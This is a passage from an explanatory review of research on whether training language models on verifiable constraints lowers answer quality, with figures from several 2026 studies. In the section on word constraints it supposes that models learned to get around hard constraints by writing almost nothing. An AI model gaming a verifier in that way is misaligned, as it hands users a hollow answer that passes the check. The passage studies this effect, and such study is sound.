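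Grading answers one at a time can also miss a loss of quality that a side-by-side comparison reveals. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked models 40 questions with and without a simple ban, such as no commas or no use of "the". When GPT-4o-mini graded Llama 3.1 8B's answers separately, the constrained answers scored 3.5% lower for quality. When the same judge saw the two answers side by side, it rated the constrained one 23.4% less comprehensive. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the separate grades combined four criteria.

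### When the constraint rules out a good answer

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Nobody could write the best summary of a text under that rule. If $Q_{\text{free}}$ is the quality of the answer without the constraint, $Q_{\text{best}}$ that of the best answer that meets it and $Q_{\text{actual}}$ that of the model's answer, the loss has two parts:

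$$Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{actual}} = (Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{best}}) + (Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{actual}})$$

The constraint itself causes the first part of the loss, and the model causes only the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro could easily have written an explanation containing exactly five numbers, so nearly all of its loss was avoidable. With the alphabetical summary, the constraint would cause most of the loss. Neither paper separates the two parts, because nobody has measured $Q_{\text{best}}$.

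A few constraints can only be met by ignoring the request. One IFBench constraint is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not answer it, and a third requires it to copy part of the prompt. A model that obeys any of these gives no answer for a judge to rate. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand for conflicts between request and constraint, but these three types are in the final list.

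But they can't explain much of the average loss. If all 58 types were equally common, these three would make up about 5% of the prompts. Even if quality on those prompts fell from 4.5 to the minimum of 1, the overall average would drop by less than 0.2 points, compared with the observed drop of 1.55.

Less extreme conflicts between the constraint and the answer may matter more. The loss was largest on IFBench's word constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Models failed these constraints most before training and improved on them most afterwards, while their answers became much shorter. This could be because the models learned to get around hard constraints by writing almost nothing. It could also be because more of the loss is unavoidable, since rules about every word restrict the content more than a rule about bullet points does.

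CALIF improved constraint satisfaction on every group of constraints without a clear loss of quality, so compliance and quality were compatible on at least some prompts in each group. It also passed fewer prompts overall, and the prompts it passed might have been the ones where compliance and quality conflicted least.

When a request and a constraint really conflict, it isn't obvious which should take priority. Pyatkin and colleagues consider a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. They found that many models prioritized the recipe, while models trained on verifiers prioritized the constraint. A user playing a word game would want the constraint met, but one about to cook would rather have the recipe. The model might help most by explaining the conflict and asking which the user prefers, but that reply would fail the verifier and probably get a poor quality score as well.

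Models don't follow one fixed order of priorities when constraints conflict. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts that no answer could fully satisfy. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models used the word anyway. When a prompt had too many constraints to meet together, they mostly dropped the hardest ones. A score from such prompts therefore depends heavily on which requirements the researchers combined.

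### Evidence without an overall grade

If quality fell only because judges like long answers, the fall should largely disappear when the judge checks separate requirements. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which use rubrics. Across five starting models and nine measures, training on verifiers alone improved 14 of 45 scores, and CALIF improved 40. The table shows three of the measures before and after training on verifiers alone. ComplexBench's utility questions cover usefulness and factual accuracy.

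| Model | AdvancedIF, every requirement met | ComplexBench, utility | ComplexBench, format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% → 12.4% | 51.1% → 40.9% | 50.7% → 50.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 23.9% → 23.6% | 54.9% → 50.9% | 51.5% → 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% → 29.0% | 60.3% → 52.6% | 55.6% → 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 41.1% → 44.6% | 63.3% → 62.6% | 57.7% → 63.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7% → 28.4% | 58.9% → 50.0% | 51.4% → 55.4% |

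Utility fell in all five models, while format, which most resembles the training constraints, improved in four. This supports the view that the answers became less useful as well as shorter. Model judges still make mistakes on rubrics, but under a rubric, extra text earns marks only if it meets a requirement.

Models that reason first also do much better. Training on verifiers alone improved 9 of their 18 scores, against 5 of 27 for the others. Perhaps reasoning helps a model find an answer that meets the constraint without dropping the content. With reasoning, the larger Qwen model improved on six of nine measures, so the damage isn't inevitable even without a correction.

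Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, so they didn't need quality ratings. They kept only the tasks that a model had solved. From each successful answer they extracted five properties, such as its length, a keyword and the method it used, and added these to the prompt as constraints. The model's first answer already met these constraints, so each task had at least one correct answer that complied with them.

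Models still failed some of the tasks they had just solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7% of its correct answers in mathematics, 92.6% in programming and 85.0% on the factual questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 50.8% in programming, despite an IFEval score of 90.9%. In a separate test with required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the constraints on average but kept only 84% of their correct answers.

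Part of this loss has nothing to do with constraints. Any change to a prompt can turn a lucky success into a failure, and Qi and colleagues started only from successes. On mathematics, they also tested prompts that were longer but had the same meaning and no new constraints. Six models kept an average of 94.6% of their correct answers with the longer wording and 89.4% with the constraints. Rewording alone therefore accounts for about half of the loss, so its effect is not "negligible," as Qi and colleagues call it. The remaining five points are fairly good evidence that the constraints themselves reduce accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran no such control for programming or factual questions, where the losses were large.

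Human ratings also fell under simple bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had ten people with scientific or technical training compare 960 pairs of answers without being told which came from the constrained prompt. They rated the constrained answers 17% less comprehensive for Mistral 7B, 27% less for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% less for Qwen2.5-7B. The team also found that only 49.8% of the facts in the unconstrained answers appeared in their constrained counterparts. A second unconstrained answer would presumably have left out some of those facts too, so the ban isn't responsible for the whole difference. Bans on bullet points and lists provide stronger evidence, because they left answers at 89% of their former length but with only 58% of the facts.

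These models could write fuller answers under the same bans. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. The figure rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. Length is only a rough sign of content, but much of the loss was evidently avoidable. All the models in the study were fairly small or old, so newer ones may do better.

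### What a decisive test would control

The first requirement is a set of prompts known to have a good compliant answer. People could write one for each prompt, or researchers could generate many answers and have people pick the best one that passes the check. That answer's rating would estimate $Q_{\text{best}}$, so researchers could subtract the part of the loss that the constraint makes unavoidable.

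Raters should be people who know the constraint, since a judge who sees only the request may mistake compliance for bad writing. They should compare two answers that pass the verifiers, one from before training and one from after. In some pairs, the two answers should be about the same length. In the others, raters could mark which facts or steps the user needs, so that an answer loses credit for leaving out something useful but not for being brief.

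Constrained decoding, which blocks a model from writing any token that would break a required format, was thought to damage reasoning. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models and traced most of the apparent damage to comparisons that used non-equivalent prompts and output formats. A test of verifiable constraints should therefore also include reworded prompts without the constraint, and repeat each original prompt to measure ordinary variation.

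To isolate the effect of the verifier reward, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of steps: one with the verifier reward alone, one with that reward plus a check on the answer, and one with an unrelated reward. They could then compare each copy's answers with the original model's, at equal length and on prompts with a known good answer. If only the first copy got worse, the likely cause would be the lack of a check on the answer. If all three got worse, the cause would be something they shared, such as the training prompts or the amount of reinforcement learning.
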